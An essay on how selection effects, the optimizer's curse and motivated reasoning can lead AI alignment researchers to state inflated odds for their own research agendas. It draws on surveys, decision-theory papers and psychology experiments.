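# Selection effects and motivated optimism among researchers about their own agendas

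## What it means for a research group to state its odds

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people overseeing them. Researchers disagree about what makes this hard and what would solve it. Some study the inner workings of neural networks, some test models for dangerous behavior, some hope to hand the research over to AI systems, and a smaller number work on mathematical theory. A research agenda, or program, is a sustained line of work built on one view of the problem and one route to solving it. Stated odds are the chance of success, in numbers or words, that researchers publicly give their own agenda.

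Researchers who state odds for their own agenda know the work better than anyone else. They also chose the agenda because they rated it highly, and they want it to succeed. Whether their odds are too high, and by how much, is an empirical question, but we can't answer it until we know what the odds refer to.

Other people act on the odds a research group states. A funder choosing between two teams with similar costs and payoffs will pick the one that claims a one in five chance of success over the one that claims one in fifty, if the funder believes both. Recruits commit years of their careers on similar grounds. An official who hears that a solution is likely within four years has less reason to slow AI development than one who hears that nobody has a workable plan. Researchers also argue about where the field's money and people should go, and *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI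 timelines* gives those arguments as one motive for the survey.

### What counts as success

OpenAI's 2023 announcement of its Superalignment team shows how one expression of optimism can cover several claims. The company set a goal of solving the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far better than any human expert at nearly every cognitive task, in four years. It conceded that success was not guaranteed but said it was optimistic that a focused effort could solve the problem. The AXRP podcast episode *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) summarized the plan as building a trustworthy AI system that does alignment research at about human level, then using that system to solve the rest of the problem. The optimism could refer to building the automated researcher, finding methods that hold for superintelligent systems, or meeting the four-year deadline,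 and these are not equally likely. The percentages that alignment leaders have given in public are ambiguous in the same way.

Suppose a team of eight wants to build a lie detector for AI models. The software would read a model's internal activity and flag statements that the model represents as false. The team could honestly give any of the numbers below as "our chance of success".

| Meaning of "success" | What would have to happen | The team's number |
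|---|---|---|
| A technical milestone | The detector catches nine in ten planted lies in current models | 70% |
| A method that works on superhuman systems | The detector does as well on models that outperform their overseers, however long that takes | 25% |
| Success by a deadline | The detector does as well on such models within four years | 10% |
| A good outcome for the world | Humanity gets through the arrival of such models without losing control of them | 60% |

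The 70%, 25% and 10% have to fall in that order because each adds a condition to the one before. Dividing each number by the one before it gives the team's odds for that step. A detector that works on current models has about a 36% chance of carrying over to superhuman ones (25 divided by 70), and if it does carry over, a 40% chance of doing so in time (10 divided by 25). The 60% is the chance that the world comes through for any reason, including that another team's method worked, alignment turned out to be easy, or governments stopped anyone from building superhuman systems. If the team thinks that chance would be 59% without its work, it is contributing one percentage point, and a funder would probably rather know that than any number in the table. Nobody on the team has been biased or dishonest so far, but someone who hears 70% will have a very different idea of the program from someone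 who hears 10%.

The philosopher Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, distinguishes the outcomes more finely. He defines failure as a loss-of-control scenario, in which AI systems that seek power against their makers' intentions become the dominant actors on the planet. People solve the problem if they avoid this scenario, build superintelligent agents, and become able to draw out the agents' main beneficial abilities safely. They can also avoid the problem by never building such agents, or "handle" it by building them without learning to use their main abilities safely, for instance by confining them to a limited set of tasks. Carlsmith deliberately sets a lower standard for solving the problem than some others do. A solution need not work for the most powerful systems possible, allow careful developers to keep pace with reckless ones, or ensure lasting safety. It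 does not guarantee safety even for the next few decades, since one developer could solve the problem in his sense while another has already lost control of a rogue system. Meeting this standard is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the world to go well.

The step from current systems to superhuman ones matters a good deal in practice. Leike, who led Superalignment with Ilya Sutskever and now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because models are not yet really superhuman. Good results on present models are therefore evidence for the milestone but much weaker evidence for the rest. *Success without dignity*, a sketch of how humanity might get through without especially good planning, draws a similar distinction. It says that aligning roughly human-level systems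 could plausibly be easy, even trivial, or fiendishly hard, and it treats what happens once such systems are out in the world as a separate "deployment problem".

### Optimism about the problem and optimism about the program

Optimism about the problem means expecting that somebody will solve it or that it will turn out not to need much solving. Optimism about a program means expecting a particular team's approach to work. People easily confuse the two, but many researchers hold one without the other.

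Adrià Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that he quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because there was "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. He saw no point because he is very optimistic about the problem. His essay *Alignment will happen by default* argues that existing tools "will probably suffice". David Dalrymple, a program director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026, according to Transformer, even assuming no further progress in alignment. His new estimate therefore includes no benefit from future research, including his own. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* harshly criticizes the field's current efforts but says that aligning superhuman systems is a solvable problem.

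It also makes sense for researchers to expect their tool to work as designed and still expect a bad outcome, because companies may not use it or because it covers only part of the problem. But if a team defines success as solving the whole problem, it cannot consistently give its program higher odds of success than it gives the problem of being solved, since the team's success is one way the problem could be solved. This is easy to check for anyone who has stated both odds.

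A group can also give every program low odds while giving fairly high odds that the problem will be solved. AE Studio, a for-profit company with an alignment research team, tells prospective recruits and funders that any single neglected approach will probably not be decisive, but that backing many of them greatly raises the chance of finding one that works. This holds if the approaches fail independently. Ten approaches with a 5% chance each have a 40% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95¹⁰). But if all ten rest on a shared premise that has a 10% chance of being true, and each has a 50% chance of succeeding if it is, then each approach still has a 5% chance, while the chance of at least one success is just under 10%. The odds for the whole portfolio therefore depend mostly on how much the approaches have in common, which can't be seen from a list of their individual odds.

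### What a survey of alignment researchers measured

AE Studio also ran the survey that people tend to use to gauge how hopeful alignment researchers are. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers from about 125 people. Respondents rated statements about the field on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", first giving their own view and then guessing the community's overall view.

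Respondents generally did not believe that current research was on track to solve alignment before artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work), or that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well. On a separate item, about having made significant progress on alignment before AGI, they were much more hopeful than they had expected one another to be, or at least not pessimistic. These answers are compatible because significant progress is a far lower bar than a solution.

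None of the reported items concerns the respondent's own agenda. A researcher may think the field is off track because too few people work on her approach, in which case her pessimism about the field and her optimism about her program have the same source. Berg and colleagues conclude that people should pursue more neglected approaches, which is what AE Studio does, and they are open about that interest. The company used the same finding to argue for more startups in *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups*. The finding may well support both conclusions, but pessimism about a field can also help promote a program that claims to differ from it.

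The survey came closest to measuring optimism among program leaders with its questions on temperament, such as whether respondents saw themselves as optimists. Berg and colleagues found a pocket of extremely optimistic people among those who lead alignment organizations. This finding is suggestive, but it concerns general outlook, and only 18% of the sample, or about 22 people, said they led or helped to lead an organization.

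There is also some doubt about who answered. In its call for participants, *Survey for alignment researchers!*, AE Studio promised a $40 donation to a safety organization for each completed survey, and in the comments it encouraged anyone associated with alignment to take part. A critic who had abandoned the survey halfway commented under AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a longer version of the results that also covers the effective altruism (EA) movement. The critic expected the respondents to be more junior and less involved than readers would picture on hearing "alignment researcher" or "org leader". AE Studio replied that about 80% of the sample had funding for their work, that about 75% had done it for more than a year, and that respondents came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, among others. This is a decent answer to the worry that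 the respondents were not researchers, but it does less to address the worry about leaders, because a list of employers does not show how senior the respondents were.

### Belief and statement

A stated figure can be too high because the speaker is overconfident, because she overstates what she believes, or both. Suppose the evidence supports a 15% chance that the lie detector will work, the team's leader sincerely believes 30%, and she tells a funder 50%. Her belief is 15 points too high and her statement adds another 20, but the funder sees only the 50%.

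The two gaps call for different remedies. An anonymous questionnaire or a private bet may bring the leader's 50% down to 30%, because it removes the audience. Neither will bring the 30% down to 15%, because she believes the 30%. Correcting that belief takes evidence about how such projects usually turn out, or criticism from people with no stake in hers. A listener who is sure that she is honest can rule out the 20-point gap but still knows nothing about the 15-point gap.

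In practice, one gap can contribute to the other. *What just happened?*, an essay on incentives in alignment research, points out that the future could unfold in so many ways that a researcher can nearly always find one in which a given line of work matters. Outside incentives, or just a strong wish to have an impact, then draw attention to the convenient scenarios. The essay's author thinks this helped people, especially in AI companies, deceive themselves and others.

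Researchers can also be under pressure to sound pessimistic. *Alignment will happen by default* says that people who work on a problem have an incentive to make it seem bigger, since their jobs and their sense of importance depend on it. A researcher under both pressures could describe the problem as worse than she believes it is and her own program as better. The survey's respondents underestimated each other's hopefulness, perhaps because they had heard statements gloomier than the speakers' actual beliefs. It is equally possible that the gloomiest people in the field write the most.

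### Scoring a set of forecasts

Judging whether researchers' odds are inflated requires comparing their stated probabilities with results. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster is calibrated, about 30% of the projects they give a 30% chance will succeed. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to projects that succeed than to projects that fail. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, reflects both. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

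Suppose ten projects run and five succeed, four from projects 1 to 5 and one from projects 6 to 10.

| Forecaster | Projects 1–5 | Projects 6–10 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Calibrated and discriminating | 80% | 20% | 0.16 |
| Discriminating but inflated | 100% | 40% | 0.20 |

A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, because each forecast misses by 0.5, and 0.5 squared is 0.25. Half the projects in this example succeed, so that forecaster is perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing between them. The inflated forecaster adds 20 points to every good estimate, which worsens the score by 0.04, the square of 0.2, but still leaves it better than 0.25. Someone who knew about the habit could subtract 20 points and recover the good forecasts, but no correction would make the constant 50% forecasts informative. An optimistic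 researcher may therefore be worth listening to, provided the optimism is fairly even.

Scores also depend on how often projects succeed. If only one project in ten does, a forecaster who says 10% every time scores 0.09 without knowing anything about the individual projects, while the one who says 50% still scores 0.25. So a score means little until one compares it with the score from always forecasting the base rate, the share of comparable projects that succeed.

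Calibration is hard to check for alignment agendas. Most teams have one agenda, and a single result can hardly show whether a stated 30% was calibrated, since both success and failure are compatible with it. Often nobody has agreed on what would count as success either. CaML's *Community polls on alignment controversies II* took a step towards scorable answers by asking respondents for their credence in a position as a percentage and by limiting forward-looking claims to roughly the next two years unless the statement says otherwise. When Berg and colleagues call alignment researchers' models of the field "well-calibrated", they mean that respondents correctly guessed which research directions their colleagues found promising, which is a different skill from knowing which research will work.

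### Where inflation can enter

A research program offers at least six openings for inflation between its first recruit and its public figure:

- When people join, they pick the agenda that looks best to them, and the option with the highest estimate tends to be one that they have overestimated, even if nobody is indulging in wishful thinking (the optimizer's curse).
- In their reasoning, they may go easier on evidence that favors the answer they want.
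- Planning leads them to add up the steps they can foresee and to leave too little room for the rest.
- When the time comes to continue or stop, they may treat the years already spent as a reason to go on, while colleagues who have lost faith leave.
- Talk within the group keeps hope in circulation, and a member who voices doubt may worry about what it does to morale.
- In a public statement, the speaker may round the figure up for funders, recruits or officials.

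## How choosing an agenda produces overestimates without any wishful thinking

A researcher can assess the available agendas honestly, join the one that seems most likely to succeed, report its odds as she sees them, and still tend to overestimate them. She may underrate agendas as often as she overrates them, but she is more likely to join one she has overrated. Economists and decision analysts have worked out how large this error is and when it disappears. Similar selection continues after she joins, as doubters leave, funders choose between teams, and newcomers learn from the past projects they can see.

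### Researchers who start from different beliefs

Van den Steen's *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (2004) derives the effect for rational agents, who update correctly on evidence and take the action they think is most likely to succeed. The agents all choose from the same list of actions, but they have different priors, the beliefs they hold before seeing the evidence, so they disagree about how likely each action is to succeed. Overestimating an action's chance of success makes an agent more likely to choose it, so he will choose actions he overestimates more often than ones he underestimates.

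Three researchers and three agendas are enough to see it. Suppose that these are their odds before any of them has joined anything.

| | Agenda A | Agenda B | Agenda C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 35% | 15% | 10% |
| Ben | 10% | 35% | 15% |
| Carla | 15% | 10% | 35% |

The three researchers' estimates average 20% for every agenda, so as a group they favor none. Anna then joins A, Ben joins B and Carla joins C, and each gives their own agenda a 35% chance. If 20% is right for all three agendas, each researcher overestimates their own by 15 percentage points. Anna thinks that Ben overrates his agenda by 20 points and that Carla overrates hers by 25, and Ben and Carla think much the same of Anna. None of them can find the error by introspection, because 35% does follow from their own beliefs.

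Anna, Ben and Carla formed their odds before they joined, so when they chose, they hadn't yet learned anything from working on their agendas that outsiders miss. Such knowledge could have explained how all three might be right about their own agendas and too gloomy about the others.

*A Model of Positive Self-Image in Subjective Assessments* (Santos-Pinto and Sobel, 2005) reaches a similar result for people's views of their own ability. In the model, people disagree about which skills make someone good at a task, and they train the skills they think matter. A driver who cares about parking will practice it, then judge everybody by their parking and conclude that she drives better than most. The same could easily happen in alignment. Someone who thinks the key is to understand a network's internals will get good at that, and may then judge other teams by how much they understand about internals.

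Van den Steen's basic model is a limiting case of this one. In his model, overoptimism grows with the number of projects to choose from and with the spread of beliefs about them. Alignment researchers have many projects to choose from and disagree widely about them. Overoptimism should be much lower in a field whose members agree on the problem and have two or three standard methods.

Overestimating one's own choice also affects how one interprets the results. Van den Steen shows that his agents credit success to their own choice of action and blame failure on outside factors. His earlier working paper, *Skill or Luck?* (Van den Steen, 2002), finds that they attribute their successes more to skill and their failures more to bad luck than an outsider would. Each member of a group may think he is the best in it, and two collaborators' estimates of their own contributions often add up to more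 than 100%.

This can come from correct reasoning. Suppose that a project succeeds only if its method is sound and outside circumstances are favorable, which everyone agrees happens half the time for the circumstances. The researcher who chose the method gives it an 80% chance of being sound, and an outsider gives it 40%. The project fails. By Bayes' rule, the researcher should now think there is a 33% chance that the method was unsound (her 20% divided by her 60% chance of failure), while the outsider should think there is a 75% chance (60% divided by 80%). Both have updated correctly, yet she mostly blames circumstances and he mostly blames the method. It would take three failures in a row, each with an independent chance of bad luck, to bring her confidence in the method below the outsider's initial 40%. The working paper concludes that such biases hinder learning, which makes sense if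 the person in charge learns so slowly from failure.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) reaches a similar conclusion from decision analysis. The problem requires only one decision maker, who has estimates of the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if the errors in these estimates average zero for each option, the chosen option will usually turn out worse than estimated, because a large positive error makes an option more likely to be chosen.

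*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example in which every option is worth zero and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85 with three options and about 2 with thirty. A decision maker who picks the option with the highest estimate will, on average, be disappointed by that amount.

Suppose a set of research agendas all have a true 20% chance of success. Each newcomer estimates every agenda's chance with an independent normal error that has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. They then join the agenda they rated highest and give that estimate when asked.

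| Agendas to choose from | Average stated odds | True chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 28% | 20% |
| 5 | 32% | 20% |
| 10 | 35% | 20% |
| 30 | 40% | 20% |

With five agendas, a newcomer avoids overrating the one she joins only if she has underrated all five, and the chance of that is 1 in 32. About 97% of the people in this field therefore state odds that are too high. Their estimates of the four agendas they turned down average about 17%, which is slightly too low, because a newcomer's five estimates still average 20%. These researchers will seem too hopeful about their own work and a little too dismissive of everyone else's, and both errors come from choosing an agenda. Averaging everybody's original estimate of an agenda, including the estimates of people who rejected it, gives 20%.

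The example makes the curse look worse than it often is, because all the agendas are equally good and only error separates them. When the options really differ, the best one is often chosen because it is better. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their paper gives figures for three options. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations. (The original paper gave the disappointment as 0.22 because of a simulation error.) If they are two standard deviations apart, the figures are 92% and 0.21. For the agendas, true chances of 10%, 20% and 30% would still leave newcomers about 5 points too optimistic on average.

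A researcher can be right to join her agenda even if she overestimates its odds of success. The blog post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) explains that an overly optimistic estimate does not mean the decision was bad. A commenter on the post adds that this kind of overestimate is common in early-stage medical research, where samples are small and the candidate that looks best is often the one with the most biased estimate.

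### Shrinkage and the prior it depends on

Smith and Winkler also proposed a remedy. The decision maker should treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and use Bayes' rule to combine it with a prior about what such options are worth. This is a form of shrinkage, which moves an estimate towards the average of comparable cases, and moves it further when the noise is larger. If the true odds and the errors both follow normal distributions, the formula is:

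revised estimate = prior mean + *w* × (estimate − prior mean)

where *w* = (true spread)² / ((true spread)² + (error)²)

Suppose that agendas have a 20% chance of success on average, that their true chances vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that researchers' estimates err by 10 points as before. Then *w* is 25 / (25 + 100), or 0.2. A researcher whose analysis gives 40% should keep a fifth of the 20-point gap between her estimate and the average, and say 24%. If her analysis had an error of only 5 points, *w* would be 0.5 and she should say 30%.

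A Bayesian who has the correct prior and shrinks properly escapes the curse altogether. With five agendas from this population, newcomers' highest estimate averages 33%. Shrinkage turns that into 22.6%, which is also the average true chance of the agendas they choose. The revised figure is the right expectation given all the estimates she has made, so it stays right when she uses those same estimates to pick an agenda. (She also gained something by choosing carefully, since joining an agenda at random would have given her only 20%.)

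Selection therefore doesn't produce overestimates in a researcher who shrinks her estimates properly. But proper shrinking requires the correct prior, and that is the assumption most likely to fail in real research. The example supplied the average of 20% and the spread of 5 points. A real alignment researcher would need a record of how comparable agendas turned out, and the field is young, with few agendas that everyone would call finished. Suppose she instead believes that agendas succeed 30% of the time on average, with a spread of 15 points. Then *w* is about 0.69, and her 33% becomes 32%, which is still nearly 10 points too high even though she followed the procedure faithfully.

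One commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* said that it wasn't obvious which prior to use in such cases, and another said that the revised figures still rest on earlier estimates and might at worst hide old mistakes. Van den Steen's agents have this problem because each would shrink his estimate towards his own prior, and their priors differ. Anna's 35% may already be the result of shrinking her estimate correctly towards her own prior.

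Shrinking by the right amount also requires knowing how large one's errors are. *Overconfidence by Bayesian-Rational Agents* (Van den Steen, 2011) shows that Bayesian agents with differing priors tend to overestimate the precision of their estimates. They give more weight to information they think is precise, so they rely too much on information whose precision they have overestimated. They tend to overestimate precision more as they get more data. A researcher in the earlier example who believed her error was 5 points when it was really 10 would shrink her 40% estimate to 30%, although the right answer was 24%.

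Shrinking every estimate equally doesn't change their ranking, but when some estimates are much noisier than others, shrinkage can change which option comes out on top. One commenter on the same post illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with its true number of coins plus some noise. The first box had almost no noise and was labeled 50. The other nine were very noisy, and the highest label among them was 60. Each of the nine held 45 coins, so anyone who chose the box labeled 60 would have ended up with about five fewer coins than in the first box. New and speculative agendas resemble the noisy boxes. If there are enough of them, one is likely to look better than the most promising established agenda, whether or not it is.

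### When the doubters leave

After people have joined a program, its average optimism can rise because the least optimistic members leave. Suppose ten researchers put the program's chance of success at 5%, 10%, 15% and so on up to 50%, for an average of 27.5%. If the three who put it below 20% leave for other work, the average among the remaining seven is 35%, although nobody has changed their estimate.

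Departures can even hide bad news. Suppose an important experiment fails and all ten researchers lower their odds by 5 points, which brings the average down from 27.5% to 22.5%. Four are now below 20%, and they leave. The six who stay average 32.5%, so an outsider who polled the team before the experiment and again after the departures would see the average rise by 5 points, although every member had become less hopeful. To detect this decline, the outsider would have to follow the same individuals, including those who left.

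Doubt about the program is only one of many reasons people leave. Optimists and pessimists would be about equally likely to leave over pay, family or a better offer, so those departures would barely change the team's average estimate of the program. The doubters who leave may also know less about the program than those who stay, in which case the higher average might be closer to the truth. But a team's agreement that its program is promising is weak evidence if anyone who disagreed would have left.

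### Learning only from projects that went ahead

A newcomer who distrusts her own estimate might look at how similar projects have turned out. Jehiel's *Investment Strategy and Selection Bias* (2018) shows how this too can produce overoptimism. His investors do not know how first impressions relate to results, so an investor with a new project looks at past projects that give him the same impression, works out their average return and invests if it exceeds the cost. He sees the failures as well as the successes, but not the projects that nobody carried out.

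Jehiel's own example concerns people deciding whether to open a business. Half of all possible businesses are lucrative and half are poor. Because people notice different things, a lucrative business looks Good to half of the people who examine it and Medium to the rest, while a poor one looks Bad to half and Medium to the rest. A business that looks Medium is therefore equally likely to be lucrative or poor, and in the example its expected return is less than the cost of opening it.

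Suppose everyone so far has acted rationally and opened only businesses that looked Good to them, so all the existing businesses are lucrative. A newcomer examines them, and half look Medium to him. Since all of those are making money, he concludes that Medium businesses are safe and opens one that has only a 50% chance of success. He has overlooked that each existing business also had to look Good to whoever opened it.

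If everyone follows his rule and opens everything that looks Good or Medium, some poor businesses open too and the record becomes less flattering. Two thirds of the existing businesses that look Medium to a newcomer are then lucrative, which is still more than the true share of half. The bias is worst when predecessors are sensible, because they filter more strictly. Jehiel shows more generally that a larger share of rational investors makes the others more overoptimistic.

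A student in alignment might overestimate her own idea's chances by comparing it with agendas that once seemed to her about as promising, a fair number of which produced something useful. Each of those agendas had also convinced someone who knew different things about it, while her idea has so far convinced only her. The right comparison would be with ideas that experienced researchers considered for a week and dropped, but those are rarely recorded.

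The effect depends on people forming different impressions of the same project. If everyone formed the same impression, a past project that looks Medium to the newcomer would have looked Medium to its founder too, and the record would not mislead anyone. The effect also requires that better impressions go with better projects. Jehiel constructs a case where they don't, and people invest too little. When both conditions hold, the bias is largest for middling impressions, because a very strong or very weak impression is enough to judge a project by.

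Experiments support the model. In *Everyday econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023) had participants invest in projects that succeeded if three ten-sided dice added up to at least 22, which happens 16.5% of the time. Each participant saw one of the dice and the results of past projects that other people had invested in. The experimenters explained the whole process, so a careful participant could have worked out the true odds and ignored the past results.

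Past results can be very misleading in this setup. A participant who sees a 7 has a 21% chance of success, because the other two dice must add up to at least 15. Suppose earlier investors all looked at a different die and invested only when it showed 8 or more. Among the projects they chose, half of those where the participant's die showed a 7 succeeded.

Participants relied heavily on the past data and invested too optimistically. The bias disappeared when the people evaluating a project saw nearly the same information. It got worse for naive participants when computer players that didn't make this error replaced one in three humans. Jehiel had predicted both results. In a second experiment, Barron and colleagues compared each person's investment choices with their choices in lotteries with known probabilities. The overwhelming majority at least partly neglected selection. Simpler setups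 reduced the mistake, but a substantial part of it remained.

Playing with dice in a laboratory is very different from choosing a scientific career, and scientists may well be more alert to biased samples than the participants were. But Barron and colleagues cite earlier research by Koehler and Mercer on fund companies that advertise only their best-performing funds, which found that expert investors failed to allow for the selection just as novices did. Participants in the dice experiment also received a full explanation of how the data arose, which a student choosing an agenda doesn't get.

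Jehiel also points to suggestive evidence from real careers. Lerner and Malmendier found that business students were less likely to become entrepreneurs if more of their classmates had run businesses before. Jehiel interprets this to mean that those classmates had started their businesses more or less at random, so their experiences gave a fairer picture than the usual success stories. If he is right, newcomers to alignment would learn a lot from people whose agendas were never promising.

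### Funders and employers

Funders repeat the researcher's choice on a larger scale. In the earlier example, researchers each chose the best-looking of five agendas and stated odds of about 32% on average. Suppose ten of them apply to a funder who has no information of its own and backs the one with the highest stated odds. If everyone's errors are independent, the winner's estimate is the highest of fifty noisy estimates and will average about 42%, while the true chance is still 20%. No applicant exaggerated, but the public will mostly hear from the funded program.

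This is close to the winner's curse in auctions and tenders, which another commenter on *The optimizer's curse* describes. The company that bids lowest for a building contract has probably underestimated the cost and may lose money on the job. A grant competition that rewards high odds of success and low budgets would favor applicants who had overestimated their odds and underestimated their costs.

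A funder with good evidence of its own would do better, particularly if its errors were mostly unrelated to the applicants'. It might also ignore stated odds and judge applicants by their track record or the quality of their argument, which could even favor calibrated people. The size of the effect therefore depends on how much an optimistic estimate helps an application.

Employers can filter for optimism without meaning to. A group that hires people who are excited about its agenda will end up with members who rate the agenda highly, and candidates who think it hopeless seldom apply. The group may have good reason to hire this way, since people tend to work harder on something they believe in. But if ten members all give the agenda a 40% chance of success, their answers are not ten independent confirmations of that figure. To find out how much hiring matters, one would also have to ask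 the people who turned the job down.

### Selection towards pessimism

People also choose whether to work on AI risk at all, and this selection can produce pessimism. Someone who thinks AI poses little danger has less reason to spend a career studying it. Suppose that informed people put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that only those who put it above 30% change careers. Those who enter the field will then average about 35%. A survey of these specialists would seem to show that experts are much more worried than everyone else, even if none of them had learned anything since they started.

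Departures can add to this selection effect. When Adrià Garriga-Alonso left the field because he was optimistic about the problem, the average view among those who remained became slightly more pessimistic. If enough people left for the same reason, the field's average level of alarm would rise, much as the average rose among the ten researchers above.

Selection also affects which arguments people discover and pass on. This was one of the forecaster Nuño Sempere's concerns in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), an essay on why very high estimates of the risk, such as 80% by 2070, made him uneasy. A community that forms around a danger will put a lot of effort into finding arguments that the danger is real, and there may be no community of similar size and talent looking for arguments that it isn't. A newcomer who weighs everything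 she reads fairly could still end up too alarmed. Sempere concluded that something had gone wrong when people treated disaster as nearly certain, not that the risk was unimportant.

Specialists may be more worried than outsiders because years of studying a danger have made them better informed, rather than because of selection. Volcanologists presumably chose their subject because volcanoes interested them, but their warnings about eruptions still deserve attention. Selection can also make the risk look smaller. A person who discovers that dangerous AI is easier to build than people think has a good reason not to publish the details, so some of the strongest arguments for alarm may never appear in public. And people who think the risk is small can choose to work at AI companies, where their views also have influence. Selection explains how specialists could be too pessimistic, but showing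 that they are requires other evidence. Newcomers could write down their estimates before they start, or a sponsor could pay people with no prior interest in AI to study the question for a few months and see what they conclude.

The people with the most reason to join an alignment program are those who think that the danger is large and the program is promising, so the same person can be pessimistic about the problem and optimistic about the program. A recruit who puts the chance of catastrophe at 35%, and the chance that her program would prevent it at 32%, expects the program to reduce the risk by about 11 percentage points. If the correct figure for both is 20%, the reduction would be 4 points. Two fairly modest errors have led her to overestimate the value of her work almost threefold, without any motivated reasoning.

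## Motivated reasoning and optimism bias in individual researchers

Wanting an agenda to succeed can raise a researcher's estimate of its odds even further. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only if they can find reasons that seem good enough. Because they look for reasons, they don't feel biased, and a researcher who fools herself this way can usually defend each step she took. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) describes people as keeping up an "illusion of objectivity" because they want to appear rational even while they favor one answer.

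### A failed experiment

Suppose Dana leads the team building the lie detector from the earlier example. The detector worked well on one AI model, but when she tries it on a newer one, it misses half the planted lies.

She thinks back over earlier tests, and the successes come to mind most easily. She asks a colleague who once rescued a similar detector for advice, and avoids the one who thinks the method is hopeless. Then she checks the test data and finds that some of the planted lies were badly worded. This is worth fixing, but the data behind her earlier success may have had the same flaw, and she never looked. She rewords the lies, and the detector fails again. She changes a setting, and it passes on the third run. Then she stops testing and writes up the result.

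The evidence that wishes affect these steps is uneven. People remember agreeable information better, but Hutmacher and colleagues report that the average effect is small and varies a lot between studies. Selective reading is easier to find. A 2009 meta-analysis by Hart and colleagues put the odds of choosing agreeable over disagreeable information at nearly two to one, and a more recent study found a similar preference in clinical psychologists making diagnoses. But it is hard to infer people's motives from what they read. Dana might avoid her harshest critic's papers because they upset her, or study them closely to refute them.

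The clearest evidence concerns how people judge information once they have it. Taber and Lodge (2006) asked people to rate political arguments and told them to set their feelings aside. Participants who had strong views and knew a lot about politics spent 25–50% longer on arguments against their own side, and used the extra time mostly to find fault. People can even reason more logically when they don't want a claim to be true. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002) gave participants a rule and asked which of four cards they would turn over to test it. When the rule implied that they might die early, about half picked the cards that could disprove it, compared with roughly 15% of participants whom the rule did not threaten.

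People's wishes can also affect when they stop checking. In an experiment by Ditto and Lopez (1992), students tested themselves for an invented enzyme deficiency with a strip of paper that never changed color. Students who were told that an unchanged strip meant they had the deficiency waited longer before accepting the result and were more likely to repeat the test.

A researcher who looks for bugs only until a run passes can become far too confident in her method. Suppose a sound method passes Dana's test 75% of the time, an unsound one passes 25% of the time, and she starts out undecided. A pass on the first run should raise her confidence that the method is sound to 75%. A pass after two failures should lower it to 25%, because the pass cancels only one of the failures. If she dismisses both failures as bugs, she will be 75% confident when the full record supports only 25%. She may be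 right about the bugs, but to treat the results fairly she would have to search just as hard for bugs in the run that passed.

### Unrealistic optimism

Optimism bias is the tendency to expect better outcomes for oneself or one's project than the evidence supports. The classic study is Neil Weinstein's *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events* (1980). He asked 258 college students to compare their chances of experiencing each of 42 events with their classmates'. On average, they rated themselves more likely than their classmates to experience the good events and less likely to experience the bad ones.

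Harris and Hahn (2011) showed that people can rate their own risk as below average, on average, even when every one of them is accurate. Suppose that 90 students out of 100 have a 2% chance of some illness and the other ten have a 32% chance, so the average is 5%. On a scale from −3 (far below average) to +3 (far above), the 90 might correctly choose −2. The ten have more than six times the average risk, but +3 is the highest answer available. The mean answer is therefore −1.5, which would look like optimism even though no student was optimistic.

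This explanation works for apparent optimism about rare misfortunes, but for a rare success, such as solving alignment, the same artefact would produce apparent pessimism. If a few agendas had most of the promise, most researchers would correctly rate their own as below average, and as a group they would look too pessimistic. If researchers turned out to rate their own agendas above average as a group, this artefact would not explain it.

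Weinstein's second study found a cause of optimism that has little to do with wishful thinking. He had students list the factors that affected their own chances, then showed these lists to a second group, who were less optimistic than students who hadn't seen the lists, though still somewhat optimistic. People apparently knew what they had in their own favor and forgot that others had advantages too. Similarly, a researcher knows a dozen reasons why her own agenda might work and perhaps two or three for a rival's. This is an analogy from students' expectations about their lives, but it suggests that researchers could check their optimism by reading the reasons their rivals give for other agendas.

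### Good news and bad news

Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011) studied how people stay optimistic when they see facts that should temper their optimism. Nineteen volunteers estimated their chances of suffering 80 misfortunes, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease. After each estimate they saw how often the event happened to people like them, and later they estimated again. They revised their estimates more when the news was better than expected than when it was worse. A researcher who learned this way would grow more confident after a run of evenly mixed results.

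Shah and colleagues (2016) objected that the design could produce this pattern without any bias. Suppose a participant thinks the average person has a 30% chance of burglary, and that her own chance is 20% because she lives on the tenth floor. She then learns that the average is 25%. The experiment counts this as bad news, since 25% is higher than her 20%. But the average is lower than she thought, so she has no reason to raise her own estimate and some reason to lower it. The analysis would record her as ignoring bad news.

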